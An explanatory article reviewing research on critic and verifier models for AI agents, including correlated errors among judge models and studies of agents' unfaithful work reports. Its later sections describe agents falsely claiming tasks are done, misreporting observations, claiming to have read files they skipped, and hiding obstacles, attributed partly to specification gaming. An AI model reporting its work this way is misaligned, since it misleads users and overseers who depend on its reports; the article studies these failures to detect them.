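Running the same critic three times and taking a majority vote had no measurable benefit over running it once. The vote missed 42 promises, and all three checks had missed 32 of them. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. A test that used only faulty runs would show its 99% recall but not its false alarms.

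Both models are old, and the planted faults were neater than natural ones. Mohammadi also let Qwen2.5 handle 60 refund cases itself. The rules found faults in 13 of these runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking critic flagged only 6 of the 13, but it flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same session. The agent said it was still looking into the matter in the planted cases, whereas in the 7 natural ones the critic missed, it looked up the order and then replied as if it had resolved the case.

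### Checking the finished work

A critic that runs at the end can judge the whole result, but a single verdict is often unreliable. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a final verifier for retail tasks rejected 83 of 137 wrong runs (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). Most of its rejections were right because most of the runs had failed. If only 5% of runs failed, the same rates would mean that only about 15% of its rejections were right.

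The trajectory may also leave out evidence the critic needs. For example, a document can look right in a screenshot even if one of its settings is wrong. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of grading 120 runs in which agents operated desktop software. A judge model that read the agent's actions and chose screenshots to inspect matched the human graders' verdicts on 95 tasks. A program that read the application's state matched them on 113.

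*Agent-as-a-Verifier* has models design and run checks in the environment the agent leaves behind. One model breaks the result down into claims, and others turn the claims into checks, run them and examine the evidence. No model can pass a claim without a check. If a check fails or can't run, the system reports the claim as "not verified".

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a simpler version of this approach helps coding agents. When an agent finished, a critic with a fresh context entered the same workspace and ran its own tests. The critic couldn't change the work, but it reported its findings to the agent, which then made repairs. The critic was a fairly cheap model, Qwen3.7-Plus, and the agents used seven coding models.

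In one task, an agent rewrote a COBOL program in Python, and the new version passed the agent's own tests. The critic then tried a subtraction with a negative result. The Python version wrote a minus sign, which the original program's number field left out, so the records no longer had the required format. The critic gave the agent this failing example, which is much easier to act on than an opinion that the program may be wrong. The agent reproduced the problem and fixed it.

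Zhang and colleagues tried four versions of this review on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Depending on the version, accuracy rose by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. The total cost was at most 1.25 times the original. The best way of making the agent recheck its own work gained about as much on SWE-bench Verified (6.2 points) but less on Terminal-Bench (6.0). Like the other designs that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish, it cost roughly one and a half times the original or more, so the critic's main advantage on SWE-bench Verified was its lower cost.

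In two of the versions, the critic received the agent's full trajectory as well as its changes to the files. This added about 2.5 points on Terminal-Bench but had no consistent effect on SWE-bench Verified, and it raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%. These results are compatible with Mohammadi's finding that a critic must see the steps, because the tasks differ. A coding critic can test the program that the agent delivers, and the benchmark doesn't score how the agent wrote it. But a refund without an eligibility check can leave exactly the same payment record as a proper one, so a critic checking refunds has to look at the steps.

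### Judging individual steps

A critic that works during a run must judge each step before the outcome is known. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill on 1,000 trajectories containing 8,509 steps. The tasks included research questions, function calls and customer service. Two people labelled each step as +1 if it was correct and helped, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, or −1 if it was wrong or harmful.

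The labels follow an error-propagation rule. Once an agent makes a mistake, later steps that depend on it also get −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If the refund agent misreads the request, the $86 payment and the message confirming it would both get −1.

Fan and colleagues gave each judge model the complete trajectory and asked it to label every step. They measured how many labels matched the human ones, and how often the judge identified the first wrong step.

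| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error identified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 57.1% | 40.7% |

A judge that labelled every step as correct would be right roughly 60% of the time, according to the benchmark's own statistics. Several small models did worse than that, and the best model was only about 20 points above it. The last column is also a lenient measure, because a judge gets credit for correctly finding no error in a run. Rahman and colleagues counted only failed runs, which may help explain why GPT-5.5 identified the first mistake so much less often in their study.

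The judges tended to call steps correct when they weren't, and they had the most trouble with neutral steps. Whether a search was useful may become clear only later, when the agent uses the result or ignores it. Fan and colleagues also describe several typical mistakes:

- The judge overlooks a small factual error or a broken rule in a long text.
- It accepts an action that has already failed, even though the agent has changed nothing.
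- It misses a subtle misuse of a tool, such as a badly formed argument.
- It invents a requirement and rejects a correct step.
- It can't tell useful exploration from pointless repetition.

Long runs made all of this harder. On the longest quarter of trajectories in each dataset, accuracy in finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points, depending on the model. An early warning could save the most work on these long runs.

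The labels aren't perfect. The two annotators, who could see suggestions from three models, agreed on 89.1% of steps. A separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without those suggestions and matched the original labels 84.1% of the time. A judge at 81.6% is therefore not far below the rate of human agreement, but that doesn't make its individual warnings dependable.

Imperfect step labels can still help a harness choose between attempts. Fan and colleagues had five judges pick one of eight attempts at each question from GAIA. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning picked a correct attempt for 56.6% of questions when it judged only the outcome, and for 64.2% when it also used its step labels to choose among the attempts it considered successful. The percentages imply a set of 53 questions, so it gained only four, but all five judges improved with step labels, by one to eight questions.

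### Training a small critic to give advice

Calling a strong model as a critic every few steps is expensive. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead trained small critics for coding agents. These critics had 4 or 8 billion parameters, often far fewer than the agents, and gave advice every 5 or 10 steps.

For each piece of advice, the critic checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and gives evidence for any it finds. It then indicates whether the agent is on track and adds one or two sentences of general guidance. Once the agent has used 100 of its 150 steps, the critic's prompt also includes a reminder to recommend submitting any useful work.

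Training had two stages. The researchers first ran coding agents on 500 practice tasks and had Claude Opus 4.6 write advice every five steps. The small critic learned to reproduce this advice from the same trajectories. It became good at identifying the agent's errors but was worse than Claude at advising what to do next. In a sample of 132 pieces of advice, a judge model rated 67% of Claude's as both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the critic's. The judge rated another 53% of the critic's advice as pointing in the right direction but too vague.

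The second stage, which only the 4B critic received, addressed this gap with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The critic wrote ten pieces of advice for the same point in a run, and Claude Opus 4.6 picked the best and the worst, judging them on correctness and clarity. Training then maximised

log σ(β[log(π(*g*)/π₀(*g*)) − log(π(*b*)/π₀(*b*))]),

where *g* is the good advice and *b* the bad. π is the probability that the critic now gives to a piece of advice, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. The value rises as the critic becomes more likely to write the good advice relative to the bad.

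### Why not tell the agent exactly what to do?

Gandhi and colleagues trained their critics to avoid giving code and commands because agents tend to copy them, a problem they call "backseat driving". In a test on 50 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 acted as the critic and gave advice every five steps. More than 30% of the lines in the agent's final patch came directly from the critic in 23 tasks when it could suggest code, compared with one task when it had to keep its advice general.

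An agent can copy a critic's suggestions without harm if they are correct. With detailed advice from Claude Opus 4.6, an agent based on Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 26.8% with general advice and 8.8% with none. But when Opus gave detailed advice, it was solving much of the task itself. A small critic would suggest wrong code more often, and the agent might copy it.

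The direct evidence for limiting small critics to general advice is weak. An 8B critic trained on general advice helped two agents solve 13.8% and 25.2% of tasks, while one trained on detailed advice helped them solve 12.6% and 24.6%. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the differences are only six tasks and three tasks. The trained critics also didn't always keep to general advice. In one case, the critic named the file and line where it thought the bug was.

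### What did the small critics gain, and at what cost?

The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each of six agents solved. The last column gives the result with the better of the trained 4B and 8B critics.

| Agent's model | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Best trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
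| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 29.4% |

The gains range from 5.6 to 16.0 points, and none is likely to be due to chance. Training mattered, since an untrained critic helped most agents only a little and made GPT-OSS-120B worse. The untrained 8B critic often ignored the required format, and 19.3% of its outputs contained commands with no basis in the agent's run. It also told agents to run a test for almost every error it found, whatever the kind of error.

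Some of the benefit came from getting agents to finish. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted its work in 36.0% of runs without a critic and in 83.4% with the best one. Among the runs it submitted, the share it solved fell from about 60% to 45%. A reminder from the harness to submit might have achieved part of GLM-4.7-Flash's gain. More frequent submission can't explain the improvement in GPT-OSS-120B, which already submitted its work in 95.2% of runs.

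The small critics were cheap to use. Advice from Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average cost of a task for the Qwen3-32B agent from $0.05 to about $0.27. With the trained 8B critic, either Qwen agent and the critic together cost $0.03 to $0.04 per task. For Qwen3-Next-80B, this was less than the agent's $0.08 cost without a critic, because it needed fewer steps. These figures exclude the cost of training.

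All six agents were weak by current standards, and a small critic may help a stronger agent less. Gandhi and colleagues' examples suggest that the critic helps most when an agent is stuck. One agent kept using a text-editing command that inserted the same function in several places. The critic pointed out the repetition and told the agent to edit the file another way, and the agent produced a correct patch ten steps later. In another task, the critic gave advice 13 times, repeatedly warning the agent that it kept rereading the same code, but the agent stopped acting on the advice.

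## Does the critic need to be a different model?

Adding a critic often changes three things at once. The critic starts with a fresh context, without the conversation that produced the agent's plan. It may be a different model, trained on different data. It may also be more capable than the agent. In April 2026, for example, GitHub added a reviewer called Rubber Duck to its command-line coding agent. The reviewer comes from a different model family (a group of related models, usually from one developer) than the agent. In GitHub's own evaluation, Claude Sonnet with this reviewer closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet and Opus, a stronger Claude model.

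That figure doesn't show which of the three changes helped, and some are harder to adopt than others. A fresh context takes one more call to the model the shop already uses, but a model from another developer may mean signing another contract and sharing customers' messages with another company.

### Why independence matters

Suppose two critics each miss 40% of the refund agent's errors, and the harness stops a refund if either critic objects. If their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the errors get past both critics. If they miss exactly the same errors, 40% get past both, because the second critic catches no additional errors.

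Most pairs fall somewhere in between. For two critics that each miss a share *m* of errors, the share that both miss is

*m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*),

where φ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. With *m* = 40% and φ = 0.4, both critics miss about 26%.

The second critic also adds false alarms. If each critic objects to 10% of correct refunds, an independent pair blocks 19% of them, so a study that counts only the errors found overstates the benefit of a second critic. If the harness acted only when both critics objected, false alarms would fall to 1%, but the pair would catch only 36% of the errors.

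### What does a fresh context change?

Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-5 judged its own patches more accurately in a fresh context. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, looked for a similar benefit with longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were then planted in each. Claude reviewed every piece both in the original conversation and in a new session containing only the finished text.

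Song first reported a clear advantage for the new session, based on the first of three runs. In a corrected version, Song excluded a run whose records looked unreliable and averaged the rest. The new session then had an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 28.6%, against 27.1% for the original conversation, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The fresh session did clearly beat a second review in the original conversation, which scored 21.7%. The prompt for that second review suggested that Claude might have missed something, and Claude's precision was lower than in a single review. Language confounds the comparison, because Claude wrote its reviews in Korean in the original conversation and mostly in English in the fresh session.

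A fresh context also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than the other models' errors. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own.

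The models probably misread the image in the same way twice. When they answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they made the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases. Likewise, a new session wouldn't correct the refund agent's mistake about the shop's refund policy.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard with multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

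Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic architecture. Accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised agreement by about 5 points, while sharing a company raised it by about 2. This is a problem for panels of critics, because developers would naturally choose the most capable models.

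The 60% covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of one model's errors that another repeats. Random choice is also a low baseline, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models agree on an answer marked wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models err on the same items. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts the correlation into the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth:

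*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more judges with the same correlation, φ, could not raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

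Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But ambiguity can't explain everything, because human annotators were worth 5.8 votes on the same measure. An operator also needs correct answers for a sample of cases to know which judge is best.

### A different model or a better one?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added reviewers from other developers to the earlier experiment: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Claude's earlier reviews, this made 900 review sessions under ten conditions. The table shows how many of the 150 planted errors different combinations found. All of these reviewers saw only the finished text.

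| Reviews | Errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 (37.3%) |
| Two by Claude, in separate sessions | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 (56.7%) |
| One each by Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 (58.0%) |

The mixed pair clearly beat two reviews by Claude. But GPT-5.4 found as many errors in one review as Claude did in two, so the mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer of these pieces. A fairer comparison is with two reviews by GPT-5.4, which found 76 of the 145 errors in the 29 pieces with complete data. The mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

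Claude and GPT-5.4 missed partly different errors. Claude missed 94, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed the same 65, or 43% of all the errors. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 36%.

A weak outside reviewer had no advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% to 24% of the errors per review, depending on whether it saw the original request, while Claude averaged 27% in a fresh session. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms apparently came from gaps in their own knowledge, usually when they stated that a real tool or feature didn't exist.

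These results are less certain than the number of sessions suggests. Song, the sole author, checked the records alone and excluded 14 failed calls as well as the unreliable run. The remaining records of Claude's reviews don't include its raw output. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors partly by looking for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some correct comments in Claude's English reviews. That would exaggerate the benefit of adding GPT-5.4. When Song repeated the comparison on another team's published data, the mixed pair's advantage was only 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2.

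A larger study gives better support to the idea of using another family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They defined a verifier's gain as

share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

Verification helped most when the verifier judged models from other families and least when it judged its own answers. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the ones it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted. Stronger models gained more from checking other models but less from checking themselves. One likely reason for the smaller gain from self-checking is that they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

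Differences in capability probably explain part of this result too. When a strong model judges other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier for it to spot than its own.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that, on all seven benchmarks, selecting answers by agreement among several models gave better results than having a model judge its own candidates. This is compatible with Kohli's results, because a panel can beat a model that judges its own work and still do no better than the panel's best member.

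### Why do studies of shared errors disagree?

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave several models the same 300 claims and the same evidence. Each model could call a claim supported, refuted or conflicting, or reply that there wasn't enough information. The researchers measured the similarity of two models' errors as

κ = (*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

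where *c* is the share of claims on which the models were both right or both wrong, and *e* is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, from different developers, scored 0.78. Qwen 27B and its smaller relative Qwen 9B scored only 0.52.

The two larger models, Qwen 27B and Gemma, often answered that there wasn't enough information to judge a claim. Qwen 27B gave that answer for 151 claims, compared with 93 for Qwen 9B. For example, one claim named two men who had received eight-month sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but didn't name the men. Qwen 9B accepted the claim, as the human annotators had, while both larger models answered that there wasn't enough information.

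Pavlíček and colleagues also built a system in which some models quoted evidence for or against a claim and an auditor model judged what each quotation showed. They compared it with Qwen 27B judging the claims alone. Among the claims that Qwen 27B got wrong alone and the system reached a decision on, the system was also wrong on 24 of 52 with Qwen 27B as auditor and 32 of 59 with Gemma as auditor. The difference could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that using an auditor from a different model family made the audit more independent.

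Qwen 27B alone got 156 verdicts right. Using the system's verdicts instead helped most when Qwen 9B was the auditor, raising the total to 186, but Qwen 9B alone also got 186 right. The models ran in compressed versions with reasoning turned off, and the researchers had developed the judge's prompt on Qwen 9B, so the larger models might do better in another setup.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* The models they tested judged whether an agent's research report or coding trajectory met a specific requirement. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding. On coding, GPT-5.4 was too strict and often treated optional conditions as mandatory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research, Claude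 was the strict one.

A small overlap can still mean that errors are correlated, because accurate models make few errors and would rarely coincide by chance. Suppose "overlap" means the errors two models share, divided by all the errors that either makes. The three models were wrong about 7.4% of the time on research, so independent errors would overlap by only

0.074 / (2 − 0.074) ≈ 4%.

The observed overlap of 16% is about four times what independent errors would produce. On coding, the error rate was about 13%, so independent errors would overlap by 7%, but the observed overlap was 21%.

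The next table gives estimates of how often two models are both wrong, which puts the studies on the same scale. The rows for Kohli and for Peng and colleagues use average error rates, and those for Peng and colleagues also depend on the definition of overlap above.

| Pair of models | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong in practice | Both wrong if errors fully overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B and Gemma, fact-checking (Pavlíček and colleagues) | 22% | 42% | 47% |
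| Average pair of nine judges (Kohli) | 11% | 19% | 32% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, planted errors (Song) | 36% | 43% | 57% |
| Frontier models, coding (Peng and colleagues) | 1.7% | 4.4% | 13% |
| Frontier models, research (Peng and colleagues) | 0.5% | 2.1% | 7.4% |

Every pair of models falls between independence and complete overlap in their errors, but the amount of overlap varies widely. Gemma repeated nearly nine in ten of Qwen 27B's errors. By the same estimate, one of the frontier models would repeat about three in ten of another's errors on research. The difference probably comes more from the models' habits than from their families. Two models that both decline whenever evidence is incomplete will fail on the same claims, whoever trained them, while a strict model and a lenient one will tend to fail on different cases.

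### Getting more from the same model

If a team has only one model, asking it the same question more than a few times adds little. When Peng and colleagues took a majority vote over repeated judgements by one model, most of the improvement came within the first three to five votes.

Changing the question or the evidence can help more than changing the model. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several reasons why a model can catch errors in its own earlier work. Comparing several attempts can reveal where they disagree. A critic can also focus on one claim, look up evidence for it, or follow a checklist based on past failures.

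Jin and colleagues tested a narrow question of this kind. The model answered the original question again, and if the new answer differed from the old one, it identified the visual detail that would decide between them. A fresh session then examined only that detail, without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. If both kinds of change matter equally, the check helps only when more than about a third of accepted answers are wrong. These small medical models easily exceeded that error rate, but most agents in daily use probably don't.

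For the refund agent, the harness could give a fresh session only the customer's message and ask which items arrived damaged. The reply should name the kettle, and ordinary code could compare the reply with the items in the $86 refund. The session's input doesn't include the agent's plan, and the question doesn't depend on any belief about refund policy.

If the shop wants a second model, it can test candidates on past refunds whose correct outcomes it knows. It can count how many errors each candidate catches that the current critic misses, and how many correct refunds each would block. The shop should also test another session of the current critic, since some of the benefit may come from checking each refund twice.

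## Can an agent's report that it has finished be believed?

The refund agent finishes by telling the customer that the $34 is on its way. The customer can't see inside the payment system, so this message is their only evidence. A run is a false success if the agent says the task is done but the state of the environment shows that it isn't. A false success is less likely to be investigated than a crash or a refusal, because the task appears to be finished.

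*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a pull request, which is a proposal to add code to a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch to the server and reported "Done". But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main copy. The tests did pass, but they didn't check where the code was pushed. The user became suspicious because the pull request still showed conflicts.

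### What do agents get wrong about their own work?

Yang and colleagues took this case from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They looked for exchanges in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, placing a few in more than one.

| Category | Claims | Example |
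|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported that a plugin should start normally after testing it with a simulated client, and it hung on the user's next attempt |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio function for a silent recording without isolating the cause |
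| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result belonged to the previous version |

In 110 of the claims in the first category, part of the required work was missing. In another 71, the work failed under a condition that the agent's report covered. For example, one agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The web page sent its own limit of 100 with every search, so the new default never applied.

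These shares cover only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted. Users can easily notice that a plugin hangs, but they may not challenge a wrong explanation of why it hung, so faulty explanations could be more common than the table shows.

Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 reports and compared them with the agents' logs to measure how common unfaithful claims are. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. An agent can miscount to-do items in a report on work it finished properly, so the 37% isn't the share of reports that falsely claim success.

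Inaccurate reports may be becoming relatively more important as agents improve. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Of these episodes, 22.6% involved an inaccurate report by the agent. The rate of episodes fell over time, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. This could happen without any increase in false reports if agents made fewer mistakes of other kinds.

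An agent's admission of failure seems to be more trustworthy than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building or improving other agents, and compared 61 final reports with the records of the work. Nine reports claimed completions that the records contradicted, but the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

### How often is a failure reported as a success?

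Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, a benchmark that checks whether a simulated company's records end in the right state. The agent claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs in the airline and retail domains, compared with 3% in telecom.

The shop would rather know how often a claim of success is wrong. In retail, there were roughly 420 false claims of success and 3,134 successful runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 12% of all such claims were false. Under the same assumption, the share in telecom was about 0.4%.

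Advani suggests that telecom agents made fewer false claims because the simulated customer could also inspect and operate the phone. An agent is unlikely to report that the phone works when the customer has just said it doesn't. However, telecom was the only domain with this arrangement, and its tasks differ in many ways from those in the other domains.

The labels are less precise than the definition of false success. A failed run counted as a false success if its final message contained a phrase such as "has been processed" and didn't admit failure. That rule would also count an agent that refunded $86 instead of $34 and truthfully reported the $86 refund. The customer would still be wrong to think the shop had handled the case correctly, but checking whether the refund happened wouldn't reveal the error.

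AppWorld, a second benchmark, simulates personal apps for shopping, email and music. It avoids the difficulty of interpreting phrases because agents can write "success" or "fail" in a status field. Agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with an informative status. This excludes runs with no status and two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished. The models were also old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

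### Why do judge models believe false claims?

Advani gave five judge models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, a sample of the τ²-bench runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task in each. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 for telling false successes from real ones. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents hadn't seen, didn't help.

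The judges relied heavily on confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated failed runs that ended in a confident claim as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than failed runs that ended in an admission. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps and no closing message, their best AUROC was 0.54. They tended to treat a long sequence as a sign of completion, even if the agent had only read data.

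Confident language can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the closing message. The judges probably also had trouble working out from a transcript what the records should contain, as did the judge that Naagarajan and Streif tested on the original τ-bench. Hiding the agent's final message removes one source of error but doesn't give the judge the evidence it lacks.

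### Can counting words do better?

A much simpler detector did better on the same benchmark. It counts the words and pairs of words in a run, gives more weight to those that appear in few runs, and learns from labelled examples which ones accompany false success. On tasks that weren't in its training data, it had an AUROC of about 0.83. A version for AppWorld counted the names of the calls instead and reached 0.95. Repeated reading followed by a claim of success was a strong warning sign, since an agent that only looks at a shopping basket can't have placed an order.

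Advani also reports that, when each method flagged 10% of runs, the word counter caught 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. Nearly half of the runs in the judge's test were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about 21% of them by flagging 10% of runs. In the word counter's test, only about 7% of runs were false successes, so flagging 10% could have caught them all. The difference in AUROC is a fairer comparison because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of runs that are false successes.

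The word counter learns associations between words and task success, without checking whether the task succeeded. These associations hold in one domain, and many involve the names of products, tools and procedures. A detector trained on airline runs might learn to associate certain phrases about reservations with failure, but those phrases never appear in retail conversations. When Advani trained detectors on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the other way round, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.69. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, one detector recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83.

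Such a detector also needs updating when the agent's model changes. One trained on runs by 2024 models scored 0.73 on runs by newer models. Even in a familiar domain, half of the runs it flagged at the 10% setting had succeeded, so the shop couldn't use it to cancel refunds. But it takes only about a millisecond per run, so the shop could use it to choose which cases a person should look at first.

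### Claims to have read every file

Some claims are about the agent's own actions, and people can check them against a log without judging the finished work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark built around such claims. In each of its five tasks, an agent must review a set of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check mathematical proofs. All the files fit in the model's context, no tool is broken, and the prompt includes an instruction to report what the review covered.

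A program counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file reached the agent or one of its helpers. A judge model then compared the final report with the list of untouched files. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused. The table shows some of the results, and its last three columns cover only incomplete reviews.

| Model | Reviews that missed at least one file | Falsely claimed full coverage | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
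|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All twelve models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Overall, 80.4% of incomplete reviews were misleading, either because the agent made a false claim or because it didn't mention the files it had skipped. Grok 4.6 rarely made false claims, so it would score well on a check for them alone, but most of its incomplete reviews left the reader unaware that it had skipped files.

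Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

Telling agents to delegate part of the work to helper agents increased the number of files they covered, but 83% to 100% of the remaining incomplete reviews, depending on the model, were still misleading.

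The rates apply to long, tedious reviews and probably overstate how often agents mislead users on ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large sets of files partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. But their measure of coverage is lenient. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half the lines, and the benchmark never counts these as overclaims.

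### Does training reward the appearance of success?

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations based on how models are trained. In the first, graders reward a report that looks successful because they can't tell, or don't check, whether the agent did the work. An honest report of partial coverage may then score lower than a false claim of full coverage, and training teaches the model to make the false claim. This is a form of specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without achieving the intended goal.

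The second explanation is what researchers call goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even if graders make no mistakes. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did what it reported, it would have earned the same reward whether it was aiming to do the work or to claim that it had, so it could have learned either goal. The difference would appear only on a harder task, such as reading 200 files, where claiming to have done the work is much easier than doing it.

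Smyth and colleagues add that training often gives one reward for a whole run, so rewarding a successful run can reinforce a false claim in it along with the useful work.

OverclaimBench doesn't test any of these explanations, because it compares finished models without varying their training. The most relevant evidence comes from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for reporting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. That result doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation, because learning to report that a task is impossible may not teach a model to report that it skipped part of a possible one.

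### Obstacles that go unmentioned

Newer models still have this problem. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

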